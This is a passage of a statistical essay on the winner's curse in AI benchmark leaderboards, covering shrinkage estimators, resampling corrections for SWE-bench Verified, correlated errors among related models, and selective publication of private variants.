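| 3 | 0.85 | 4.1 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.3 points | 6.1 points |
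| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.9 points | 7.9 points |

Going from 10 models to 1,000 only about doubles the bias, and quadrupling the number of questions would cancel that increase. In the James–Stein example, the best of eight models scored 62%, 7 points above the group mean. If all eight were equally skilled, the top score would still be about 7.1 points above the mean on average (1.42 × 4.97).

### When the models differ in skill

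For two models, there is a formula that allows for a real difference in skill. Suppose model A's true lead over model B is d, their errors are εA and εB, and D = εA − εB has standard deviation s. If A wins, the winner's error is εA. If B wins, it is εB, which equals εA − D. Since εA averages zero, the winner's average error is the average of −D over the cases where B wins, counting all other cases as zero. For a bell curve, this is

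s × φ(d/s),

where φ is the standard normal density. The bias is 0.40s when the models are equally skilled, 0.24s when the true lead is s, and 0.05s when it is 2s.

Giving both models the same questions reduces the bias, because s is the standard error of the difference between their scores. For k equally skilled models whose errors have correlation ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times as large as with independent errors.

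On ExpertCrowd-SWE, s is about 2.8 points for the top two models. Considering only those two, the leader's score of 67.3 would be about 1.1 points too high on average if the models were equally skilled, and about 0.5 points too high if the true lead were 3.6 points.

The bias persists even when the best option usually wins. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) studies the same problem in choices between options with uncertain values. One of its examples has three options with equally spaced true values. Smith and Winkler corrected the results in 2007 because an error in their simulation had understated the bias.

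| Gap between neighboring options (standard errors) | Chance of choosing the best | Overstatement of the chosen option (standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

### Estimating the best model's true performance

Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Inventing a coin-flip classifier*, imagine a contest to predict 20 flips of a fair coin. A single guesser has a 0.0002 chance of getting at least 90% right. With 1,000 independent guessers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0002)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.18. If one does, the organizers might announce that someone can predict coin flips.

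Real contests are larger but have the same problem. Møllersen and Holsbø simulated 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories), each with a true accuracy of 90%. The top score averaged 92.94% on 1,000 test cases, 91.73% on 3,000 and 90.96% on 10,000, so its excess over 90% shrank roughly as the 1/√N rule predicts. A new classifier with a true accuracy of about 91.1% would be better than all 1,000, but on 3,000 test cases it would have only about a 10% chance of matching their average top score.

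Møllersen and Holsbø try to estimate the true performance of the best classifier without knowing which one it is. Its skill may be higher than that of the classifier with the top score. They use the positive-part James–Stein rule with several targets, including the average score and one of their own, "JS max". To find that target, they treat the shrunken scores as true skills, simulate the contest, and adjust the target until the expected top score in the simulation matches the actual top score.

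They tested these estimates on four simulated contests in which the best true accuracy was 90%. In contests with unequal skills, the skills were spread evenly over 2.5 points.

| Simulated classifiers | Average top score | Shrunk toward the average | JS max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, independent errors | 91.73% | 90.00% | 91.25% |
| Unequal skill, independent errors | 91.29% | 88.75% | 90.84% |
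| Equal skill, correlated errors | 91.40% | 89.99% | 90.77% |
| Unequal skill, correlated errors | 91.01% | 88.74% | 90.48% |

JS max removed between about 28% and just over half of the bias. Shrinking toward the average gave an almost exactly right estimate when skills were equal, but an estimate more than a point too low when they weren't.

The low estimates probably come from a mistake in how Møllersen and Holsbø applied the rule. In the second row, the estimate of 88.75% is the average skill of the whole group, so the rule has removed all the differences between classifiers. But skill varies more than noise in that group, with a reliability of about 0.61, so the ordinary James–Stein rule would give the top classifier about 88.75 + 0.61 × 2.54, or 90.3%. The published figures are consistent with using the variance between classifiers' scores as the noise variance, which would shrink any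 large group almost completely to its average, however much its members differed.

The same problem appears in their analysis of real contests. A contest to predict obesity risk tested 3,558 teams on 13,840 cases, and the top score was 91.16%. The noise in each score was about 0.3 points, much less than the spread between teams, so ordinary shrinkage would barely change the top score. But Møllersen and Holsbø report 86.87% for shrinkage toward the average and 90.50% for JS max. About a quarter of the teams scored above 90.50%.

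Their result for a melanoma contest is harder to believe. Teams were scored by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random melanoma a higher score than a random harmless lesion. JS max lowers the best AUC from 0.949 to 0.899, but almost two thirds of the teams scored above 0.899. If no team's true AUC was higher than that, each team had at best about an even chance of scoring above it. Two thirds could do so only if a shared error raised their scores, but the analysis assumes independent errors.

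In a contest to identify diseases in photographs of cassava leaves, the winner scored 91.32% and the runner-up 90.43%. Møllersen and Holsbø conclude that luck is unlikely to explain the winner's score and that James–Stein shrinkage is unsuitable here, because it shrinks a real outlier along with the lucky scores. They describe their own method as a heuristic, and it can't be checked against real contests because the true values are unknown.

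### Why the right prior makes further correction unnecessary

A posterior mean already corrects for the winner's curse if the prior is right. Once all the scores are known, learning which one is highest adds no information, so the leader's expected skill is still its ordinary posterior mean. Over many leaderboards, the leader's posterior mean equals its actual skill on average. The same is true for any model chosen using the scores alone, such as the one in fifth place.

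In the earlier example of twenty models, the top score averages 73.1%. With a reliability of 0.51, the posterior mean skill for that score is 60 + 0.51 × 13.1, or about 67%, which is also the average skill of the top-scoring models.

Smith and Winkler recommend this approach for decisions in general, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains.

The argument averages over many leaderboards whose skills are new draws from the prior, so it fails if the real distribution of skill is different. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that people's priors are usually wider than the true distribution, which leaves some of the bias in place. If someone analyzes the twenty models with a prior standard deviation of 10 points instead of 5, the reliability appears to be 0.81 and the leader's estimate averages 70.5%. Shrinkage then removes only about 40% of the bias,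 even though every step after the choice of prior is correct.

Tweedie's formula shows which feature of the prior matters. Let f(x) be the density of measured scores across the population, and let v be the noise variance. Then

E(θ | x) = x + v × f′(x)/f(x).

The proof starts from the density f(x), which is the bell curve centered on θ, averaged over the prior. The slope of that bell curve at x is its height times (θ − x)/v, so f′(x)/f(x) is the average of (θ − x)/v among models that score x. Multiplying that average by v and adding x gives the posterior mean.

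The correction therefore depends on how quickly scores become rarer around x. If higher scores are much rarer, a model that reached x probably had good luck, and its estimate should fall a lot. When f is a bell curve, the formula gives the usual shrinkage toward the mean. In *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011), Efron credits Herbert Robbins with first reporting the formula in 1956 and studies it as an empirical Bayes correction for the largest estimates in a big collection. The formula needs only the distribution of scores, which is observable, not the prior.

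Estimating f is difficult in its tails, where scores are scarcest. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, note that the empirical Bayes correction minimizes squared error if f is known. In practice the tails must be estimated, so other methods may do better for the largest values. Hayashi (2025) warns that the choice of prior strongly affects the results of Bayesian models for large datasets. García Rasines, in *Selective Inference*, traces the discussion of whether to make an additional adjustment for selection back to a 1994 paper by Philip Dawid.

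### Correcting scores by resampling

Xu and colleagues estimate the winner's curse without a prior. They repeatedly draw smaller sets of tasks from the benchmark, rank the models on each set, and measure how much luck inflates each winner's score.

For a benchmark with N tasks, each resample contains m = N⁰·⁹ tasks, rounded down. With 500 tasks, m is 268. The same task can appear more than once, and each draw keeps every model's result on that task, so any correlation between models carries over. The adjustment for position k on the leaderboard is

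√(m/N) × the average of (resample score − full score),

where each resample contributes the two scores of whichever model came kth in it. Xu and colleagues average over 5,000 resamples and subtract the adjustment from the score in that position.

The resamples are smaller than the benchmark because the ordinary bootstrap treats observed gaps as real, which here would underestimate the role of luck. Suppose two equally skilled models scored 2 points apart. A resample of 268 tasks has about 1.37 times as much noise as one of 500 but the same average gap, so the resampled scores look more like those of equally skilled models. The factor √(m/N) then scales the result back to the noise in the full benchmark.

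The method assumes that the group of models is fixed, that tasks are drawn independently from one population, and that each result is scored between 0 and 1. For their proof, Xu and colleagues also assume that models fall into tiers, with exactly equal skill within each tier and real gaps between tiers. They prove that the remaining bias shrinks faster than 1/√N as N grows, provided that m also grows and m/N approaches zero.

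Real benchmarks are far from that limit. With m = N⁰·⁹, the ratio m/N is 0.54 for 500 tasks and would fall to 0.1 only with ten billion tasks. The case for using the method on a real leaderboard therefore depends more on tests of its performance than on the theorem.

No theory gives the best value of m for a particular benchmark, so Xu and colleagues tried different exponents on simulated leaderboards where they knew the true skills. When the models differed in skill, whether by a little or a lot, an exponent of 0.9 gave errors within 8% of those from the best exponent. When all the models were equally skilled, smaller exponents did better, and with 100 models the errors from 0.9 were about 50% larger than those from the best exponent. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimated bias in the top score is 1.12 points with an exponent of 0.9 and 1.91 points with 0.4. The default exponent of 0.9 gave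 the smallest adjustment on all 14 benchmarks they studied.

### The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard

Xu and colleagues applied their method to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of February 27, 2026. The leaderboard had 173 entries, scored on 500 tasks, and each entry was a model combined with the software that ran it. Two entries, both using Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first place with 79.2%. Because of the tie, Xu and colleagues averaged the adjustments for first and second place and lowered both scores by the result, 0.90 points, to 78.3%. The third entry fell from 78.8% to 78.2%, so its gap to the leaders shrank from 0.4 points to 0.1.

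If all 173 entries had the same skill and independent errors, the top score would be about 4.9 points too high, much more than the adjustment of about one point. The actual bias was smaller because most entries were well below the leaders and had no realistic chance of coming first. Sharing the same tasks reduced it further.

The resamples also show how uncertain the order is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third entry in 26.4%, counting ties as shared wins. Xu and colleagues give each entry a range of positions that covers at least 80% of its resampled ranks. They put entries in the same tier if their ranges all share at least one position. Both leaders had ranges from 1 to 6 and were in the top tier, which had 13 entries with 80% ranges and 29 with 99% ranges.

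SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from only 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project may not be independent. When Xu and colleagues let results vary by whole projects rather than by single tasks, the adjustment for first place stayed almost the same, at 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to 4. Assuming that tasks are independent therefore affects the tiers more than the estimated bias.

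The record score on this benchmark rose 13 times during 2025, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Seven of the gains were smaller than the 0.9-point adjustment. The earlier records were probably too high as well, so those seven gains may still reflect real improvement. To judge a gain, we would need the standard error of the difference between the new record and the old one.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the adjustment to the top score ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench, which has 988 tasks, to 3.86 points on LiveBench's instruction-following test, which has 50. It exceeded one point on seven of the benchmarks. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing these adjustments with the original scores, rank ranges and tiers in what they call a Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report, or RULER.

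They estimate that a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to reduce the bias for first place to half a point, and about 63,000 to reduce it to a tenth of a point. These estimates assume exact ties within tiers. The adjustments correct only for luck in which tasks a benchmark contains, not for run noise, models that saw the tasks in training, or developers who tuned their systems to the benchmark.

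### Testing the adjustment on held-out tasks

To check the adjustment on real data, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, ranked the models on one half, and scored the same models on the other. Picking the winner by its score on the first half inflates that score but not its score on the second. They repeated the split 200 times per benchmark and averaged the differences between the two scores.

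Adjustment reduced the average size of the error at rank 1 from 2.38 points to 0.73 across the 14 benchmarks, and by 47% to 55% at ranks 2 to 5. These errors are larger than they would be on the full benchmarks, because halving the number of tasks multiplies the bias by about √2.

| Benchmark | Error at rank 1 before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | +1.96 | +0.18 |
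| LiveBench instruction following | +7.83 | +3.22 |
| Tau2-Bench Airline | +4.35 | −1.59 |
| Tau2-Bench Telecom | +0.22 | −0.41 |
| LiveBench, all categories | +0.24 | −0.61 |

The adjustment reduced the error at rank 1 on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The exceptions are the last two benchmarks in the table, where the top model was well ahead. The top model came first in 94% of full-benchmark resamples for Tau2-Bench Telecom and 99% for LiveBench, so there was little luck to correct for.

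A simpler example from the same study shows that the method can overcorrect when one model is clearly better. Two models have true accuracies of 50% and 60%, and each attempts 500 tasks with independent errors. By the formula for two models, the winner's score is about 0.008 points too high. The method subtracts 0.18 points on average, because the smaller resamples make the weaker model seem more likely to win than it is. With resamples of 41 tasks, it would subtract 0.82 points. When the true accuracies are 50% and 50.5%, the method works well, reducing a bias of about 1.2 points to 0.2.

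### Resampling compared with empirical Bayes

Xu and colleagues also compared their method with shrinkage. They left out 28 SWE-bench Verified tasks that every entry solved or every entry failed, and fitted a model to the rest in which each entry has an ability and each task has a difficulty that affects all entries. They used it to generate 100 artificial leaderboards, each with 173 entries and 472 tasks, so they knew the true skill behind each score.

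Their empirical Bayes method was the beta-binomial model, with one beta prior fitted to all 173 entries. They also tried ordinary resampling, which draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, and a correction based on the error from repeatedly splitting the tasks in half. The table gives the results for first place, in percentage points.

| Method | Average correction | Remaining bias | Root mean squared error |
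|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.41 | 1.97 |
| Beta-binomial empirical Bayes | 0.32 | +1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary resampling | 0.95 | +0.46 | 1.62 |
| Resampling fewer tasks | 1.20 | +0.21 | 1.55 |
| Splitting the tasks | 1.35 | +0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes removed 22% of the bias, compared with 85% for resampling fewer tasks. The reason is that the prior has to be wide enough to cover all 173 entries. For illustration, suppose their skills have a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 20 points. The formula from the section on benchmark noise gives

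α + β = (0.5 × 0.5)/0.2² − 1 = 5.25.

The prior therefore counts as about five imaginary tasks, added to 472 real ones. If the leader scores 80%, its estimate moves toward the mean by

5.25/(472 + 5.25) × 30 points ≈ 0.33 points,

close to the average correction of 0.32 in the simulation. The benchmark separates strong entries from weak ones so reliably that the model finds little noise to remove. But first place depends on small differences between a few strong entries, where luck matters much more. A prior with a standard deviation of about 10 points would remove the full 1.41 points from the leader, but it would be much too narrow for the whole group.

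This tests only one prior, not empirical Bayes in general, and a prior that describes the top entries better could correct more. Xu and colleagues also note that their beta-binomial model ignores the correlation between entries that attempt the same tasks. But that probably doesn't explain why the correction is small. Luck that entries share doesn't affect which one comes first, so accounting for it would reduce the relevant noise and make the model shrink the top score even less.

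The two methods differ less in overall accuracy than in bias. For the top score, the root mean squared error was 1.75 points with empirical Bayes and 1.55 with resampling fewer tasks. At rank 2 it was 1.74 with both methods, and at rank 3 it was 1.79 and 1.78 respectively. Most of the error in a single leader's score is random noise that neither method can remove.

The leader's error also varies more after resampling than after empirical Bayes. Mean squared error is squared bias plus variance, so the table implies standard deviations of about 1.54 and 1.36 points, respectively. The resampling adjustment seems to be smallest when the leader has been luckiest, probably because luck widens the leader's gap over its rivals and the method treats much of that gap as real. Empirical Bayes does the opposite because it subtracts more from higher scores.

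Resampling is therefore the better way to estimate how inflated top scores are on average, at least for a crowded leaderboard like this one. Its advantage is smaller for estimating one leader's skill, and if that leader is far ahead, the uncorrected score may be a better estimate.

Geneticists face the same problem when they look for variants associated with a trait, because the strongest measured associations tend to be overestimates. Forde and colleagues compared several corrections on simulated data and on data for body mass index, type 2 diabetes and height. Widely used methods that correct each variant separately tended to perform poorly. The other methods, including empirical Bayes and a new form of bootstrap, had more similar results, and the bootstrap was very competitive. Genetic studies often rank close to a million variants, which gives empirical Bayes far more information about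 the shape of the prior than 173 leaderboard entries.

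## When models are not exchangeable

Fitting a single prior to a group of models assumes that they are exchangeable, meaning that nothing we know before seeing the scores distinguishes one from another. Leaderboards often break this assumption, since their models differ in size and age and many share an ancestor. On simulated SWE-bench leaderboards, fitting one prior to all 173 entries corrected only 22% of the bias in the top score, because the spread of the whole group was a poor guide to the few entries competing for first place.

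Formally, the skills θ₁ to θₖ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same however we shuffle the labels. With models A, B and C, the chance that A's skill is above 70% and B's is below 50% must equal the chance that C's is above 70% and A's is below 50%, and likewise for every other such statement. Exchangeable models don't have to be equally skilled. If we know that one of eight models is far better than the rest, but not which one, the eight are exchangeable, and they stop being exchangeable once we learn which one it is.

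Exchangeability is therefore a judgement based on what we know beforehand, not a physical property of the models. Someone who gets only the scores of eight models labeled A to H has no reason to treat any of the models differently. A colleague who knows that models A to D are ten times larger than the others does, and can make better predictions from the same scores. This knowledge can matter a lot, since *AI Cartography* links about 40% of the variance in Open LLM Leaderboard scores to model size.

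The James–Stein guarantee does not require exchangeability, because it holds for any fixed set of skills. *Sharp regret bounds for empirical Bayes and compound decision problems* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2021) describes the best rule for fixed skills among those that apply one formula to every score and ignore the models' names. That rule is the posterior mean under a prior that matches the group's actual distribution of skills. For ten models, the prior puts a tenth of the probability on each of the ten true values. A prior can therefore describe a group of models even if no random process produced them.

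But these results concern accuracy over the whole group. Estimates for a recognizable subgroup, such as the newest models, can all be wrong in the same direction. 95% intervals can contain the true skill of 95% of models in the whole group but of a much smaller share of that subgroup. Comparisons can also be unfair, because two equally skilled models may get different estimates on average if the common target suits one better.

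### Clusters

Suppose half the models on a leaderboard have skills near 40% and half near 80%. Within each half, skill has a standard deviation of 2 points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 4 points. Over the whole leaderboard, the skill variance is 20² + 2² = 404 and the noise variance is 16, so the reliability is 404/420, or 0.96. Within either half, the reliability is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2.

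Shrinkage with a single bell-curve prior therefore keeps 96% of each model's distance from the overall mean of 60, when it should keep 20% of the model's distance from the mean of its own half.

| Score of a strong model | Estimate from one prior | Estimate from its own half |
|---|---|---|
| 88 | 86.9 | 81.6 |
| 80 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| 74 | 73.5 | 78.8 |

The best models in each half get estimates that are too high, and the worst get estimates that are too low. The model that scored 74 was probably unlucky, so its estimate should rise toward 80, but the single prior lowers it toward 60.

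Among ten strong models, the top score averages 86.9, while the skill of the model that earned it averages 81.4. The single prior removes only about one point of this 5.5-point excess. It also makes the order within each half look too certain. For two strong models 5 points apart, it gives an 81% chance that the higher scorer is better, when the correct chance is 65%.

Shrinkage still reduces the total error here, as the theorem implies, but only by about 4%. Shrinking each half toward its own mean would reduce it by 80%.

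Polyanskiy and Wu give a small example with ten measurements, each with a noise variance of 1. Five are low, ranging from −2.43 to 1.52 with an average of about 0.1, and five are high, ranging from 8.3 to 10.61 with an average of about 9.7. Polyanskiy and Wu call shrinking all ten toward one mean "unnatural" and suggest applying James–Stein to each group separately. For all ten together, the sum of squared deviations is 246, so the shrinkage factor is 1 − 7/246 = 0.97. Applied separately, the rule gives factors of 0.84 for the low group and 0.38 for the high group. The largest value, 10.61, falls to 10.45 in the first case and 10.03 in the second. By Stein's unbiased risk estimate, the total error falls from 10 to 9.8 with one group and to about 8.5 with two. (The second figure is slightly optimistic, because it ignores the fact that the data suggested the split, but the gap between the groups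 is nearly seven noise standard deviations wide.)

The ten measurements could still be exchangeable if nobody knew beforehand which ones would be high. In that case, the error is assuming a bell curve, and a prior with two peaks would fix it without any labels. Knowledge about individual models matters more when the clusters overlap. A score of 60 could come from a lucky small model or an unlucky large one, and we need to know the model's size to judge which is more likely.

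### Outliers

Suppose ten models score 50 on average. The standard deviation is 3 points for their skills and 5 for the noise, so the reliability is 9/34, or 0.26. A new model then scores 70. A prior fitted to the first ten gives it an estimated skill of 50 + 0.26 × 20, or about 55, with a 95% interval from about 50 to 60.

If the new model is another draw from the same population, 55 is right. A skill of 70 would be almost seven standard deviations above the mean, so luck is a much better explanation for most of the gap. However, this population would produce a score of 70 or more only about once in 3,300 draws, so the score is also evidence against the prior. If we knew in advance that the model used ten times as much computing power as the others, we had no good reason to treat it as exchangeable with them, and 55 is probably much too low.

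Including the new model in the fit changes the result considerably. Suppose the ten original scores have a variance of 34, the sum of a skill variance of 9 and a noise variance of 25. Adding a score of 70 raises the mean to 51.8 and the variance to 67. Subtracting the noise variance leaves an estimated skill variance of 42 instead of 9, which raises the reliability to 0.63. The new model's estimated skill is then about 63.

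This makes the estimates for the other ten models worse, because they also keep 63% of their scores' distance from the mean. The estimate for a model that scored 56 rises from 51.6 to 54.4. Their expected squared error rises from about 6.6 to 11.5, still well below the raw scores' 25. In a much larger group, one outlier would hardly affect the fit, so the estimates for the ordinary models would stay good, but the outlier's estimate would again be pulled almost all the way to the mean.

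Roberto Clemente had a similar effect in Efron and Morris's baseball test, where his reputation meant that he was not exchangeable with the other 17 players. Applied to ordinary batting averages, the James–Stein rule lowers his early average from .400 to .294. Without him in the fit, the shrinkage factor would drop from 0.21 to 0.06, and his estimate would be only .266. He batted .346 over the rest of the season, so including him improved his estimate but still left it much too low.

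### Models from the same family

Two versions of one base model are likely to have similar skills. If A and B are such versions and C is unrelated, we expect A's skill to be closer to B's than to C's. Swapping the labels of B and C would change that expectation, so the three aren't exchangeable. AI Cartography points out that many of the 4,000 or more entries it studied on the Open LLM Leaderboard are adapted, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as independent makes results look too precise and gives the largest families too much influence.

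Leaderboards for software agents have the same problem. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, examined the two main SWE-bench leaderboards as of September 2025. SWE-bench Lite had 79 entries but only 52 distinct approaches, and SWE-bench Verified had 133 entries but only 59. Three academic institutions had submitted 39 of the Verified entries. Entries with different approaches can also share a language model. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) counts 16 entries that used only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 11 that used only Qwen2.5.

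A simple formula shows how much information these relationships can remove. Suppose a leaderboard has 100 models in ten families of ten, and 80% of the variance in skill is between families. For estimating the average skill of the population, and ignoring noise, the 100 models are worth

100 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) ≈ 12

independent ones. The estimate of τ² also depends mostly on ten families, so it is much less certain than a sample of 100 would suggest.

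One large family can also move the target. Imagine ten unrelated models that average 60%. A developer then adds 20 versions of a model that scores 45%, and the group mean falls to 50. For any model that keeps half its distance from the mean, the estimate drops by 5 points, although nothing about that model has changed. (In practice, the wider spread would also weaken the shrinkage.)

Related models can share luck as well as skill. The questions on a test may happen to suit every model built on one base model, so the whole family scores too high. Even unrelated models have correlated errors when they answer the same questions, and being related tends to increase the correlation.

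*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8.

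Family explains only part of this, though. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when their developers and architectures differed. They also found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Developer names and documentation may therefore not reveal some relationships between models.

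The uncertainty in a ranking depends on the correlation between models' scores, which isn't the same as their agreement on wrong answers. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) estimated this correlation for 12 families on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The median was 0.71 within families and 0.50 between models from different developers. With those figures, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is about 24% smaller when they belong to the same family than when they come from different developers. Using one average correlation for every pair therefore overstates the uncertainty of comparisons within a family and understates it for comparisons between families.

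These correlations depend on the test and on what we resample. For five versions of one small Qwen model, Yang and Chen found a correlation of about 0.9 when they pooled all the questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K, but only 0.46 when they averaged the two benchmark scores. GSM8K, the smaller benchmark, contributes 91% of the noise in that average, and the versions' errors were less alike on it. When they resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

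Votes between related models show a similar pattern. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the decisive votes between them, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%. Strengths and weaknesses that two answers share cancel out, so the remaining differences decide the vote.

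| Relationship | Increase in log-odds over the Bradley–Terry prediction | Implied correlation, if unrelated models have 0 | If unrelated models have 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 37% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Sizes of one generation | 26% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Other models from one developer | 12% | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Correcting for this made the predicted odds between relatives more accurate but barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

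The family effect doesn't appear everywhere. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The models' average errors on each question correlated at about 0.65 by outlier-resistant measures. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than models from different families, so grouping by family would have missed most of the dependence.

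Strong correlations leave little independent evidence even in a varied group. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to classify 1,000 pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. With that correlation, no number of extra judges could bring the total above 2.6. This counts independent votes, not independent draws of skill. Models can make many of the same mistakes and still differ widely in how many they make.

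In extreme cases, the James–Stein guarantee also fails for related models, because it assumes independent errors. If a benchmark lists five exact copies of each of two models, and the copies give identical answers, the ten entries contain only two independent scores. Stein proved that no method dominates the raw averages for two means, and this remains true when each is listed five times.

### Publishing only the best variant

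A developer can test many versions of a model in private and publish only the one with the highest score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Chatbot Arena had let some companies do this. The paper identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4, and ten from Google.

To see how much luck could contribute, they submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. The copies got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. From the published intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so the 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. Chance could easily produce a gap that size, but a developer who publishes the better result benefits from it. With ratings that noisy, the best of 27 identical variants would be rated about 22 points too high on average.

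How much private testing raises ratings in practice is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their text gives it as roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the result depends entirely on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena puts the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, explains that its own simulation used identical submissions.

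Luck alone could plausibly produce LMArena's figure, since the formula for equally skilled models gives about 14 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. But real variants differ in skill, so choosing the highest-rated one also selects for skill. Two versions of a larger Aya model got ratings of 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, and part of that gap is probably real. A real gain isn't a statistical error, since users get the better model, but it favors developers who can run more tests.

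New votes remove the luck from a published rating, because nobody used them to choose the variant. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants but marks a score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release. This doesn't reveal how the rejected variants did. The programmer Simon Willison criticized Arena's first response for ignoring the hidden results, which would help people judge how well a company builds models. The Open LLM Leaderboard was stricter, and made every submitted result public and permanent to discourage selective reporting, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). But its testing software was also public, so developers could still run the tests themselves before submitting.

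Shrinkage can correct for this selection if the prior describes the variants before anyone chose among them. Suppose the variants' skills are independent draws with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 3, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten scores averages 59, and the true skill of the variant that earned it averages 52.4. The usual formula gives the same value, 50 + 0.26 × 9 ≈ 52.4, without adjusting for the hidden tests.

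The leaderboard shows only the scores that developers choose to publish. If every developer publishes the best of ten, the published scores average 59, and shrinking them toward their own mean leaves that average unchanged, so the models are still overrated by 6.6 points on average. No analysis of the published scores alone would reveal this. If only some developers select their scores this way, their models aren't exchangeable with the rest, and their inflated scores make a common shrinkage target too high for the other models.

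Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead is no longer significant. The answer depends on how correlated the variants' scores are, because near-identical variants offer fewer chances to be lucky. In their scenarios, testing 27 variants required the same correction as 5 to 19 independent tries. The leader of the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard was 2.61 standard errors ahead of the model it was compared with. If the variants' scores had correlations of around 0.4 to 0.6, that lead would remain significant with roughly 13 to 17 hidden variants, but not with 27.

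Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that a model was better than a neighbor from another developer, and 391 lacked statistical support even without an allowance for hidden variants. The allowance could therefore change the result for only three claims. Their count of 27 variants comes from Chatbot Arena, and they have no evidence that developers tested that many for the Open LLM Leaderboard.

### Release dates and numbers of trials

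Newer models tend to be better, so a leaderboard that covers several years mixes different populations. Suppose typical skill rises steadily from 50 to 70 over two years, individual models vary around that trend with a standard deviation of 3 points, and the noise in scores has a standard deviation of 5 points. An analyst who ignores the dates would estimate a mean of 60 and a skill variance of about 42, which gives a reliability of 0.63.

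A brand-new model that scores 70, exactly on the trend, then gets an estimate of 66.3, while a two-year-old model that scores 50 gets 53.7. Shrinkage toward one mean underrates the newest models and overrates the oldest, so progress looks slower than it is. For the newest models, a nominal 95% interval contains the true skill only about 89% of the time, and nearly all the intervals that miss it are too low.

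Release date is an imperfect guide to skill. Martinez and Franch found several low-scoring SWE-bench Verified entries from August 2025, most of which ran the same simple agent with different models. A trend fitted to submission dates would have overestimated their scores.

The number of trials can also be related to skill. Singh and colleagues found that the most heavily sampled models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's Chatbot Arena votes, compared with 3.3% for Reka. LMArena replied that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve users' experience. According to the current policy, sampling is typically uniform, with some adjustments, and reweighting keeps the scores unbiased. Even with unbiased scores, shrinkage can produce poor estimates if the number of votes predicts skill.

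Standard shrinkage assumes that a score's standard error is unrelated to the skill behind it, which *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters* (Chen, 2022) calls prior independence. Shrinkage moves noisier scores further toward the common mean. If models with noisy scores are usually better or worse than average, the scores that move furthest are pulled toward the wrong value.

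Chen's main example uses estimates of how likely children from poor families are to reach high incomes in thousands of US neighborhoods. Neighborhoods with fewer poor families have noisier estimates, and poor children tend to do better there. Shrinking all the estimates toward one mean therefore underrates many of the best neighborhoods. For a few of the 15 outcomes Chen studied, choosing neighborhoods by shrunken estimates gave worse results than choosing by raw ones. In simulations based on the same data, standard shrinkage achieved on average 70% of the possible reduction in squared error, and as little as 40% for some outcomes.

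On a leaderboard, the error can be in either direction. Suppose well-tested models average 60% and have answered 1,000 questions each, while lightly tested ones average 50% and have answered 40. Within each group, skill has a standard deviation of 4 points. If the groups are the same size, the overall mean is 55% and the overall variance in skill is 41. The reliability is about 0.94 with 1,000 questions and 0.40 with 40.

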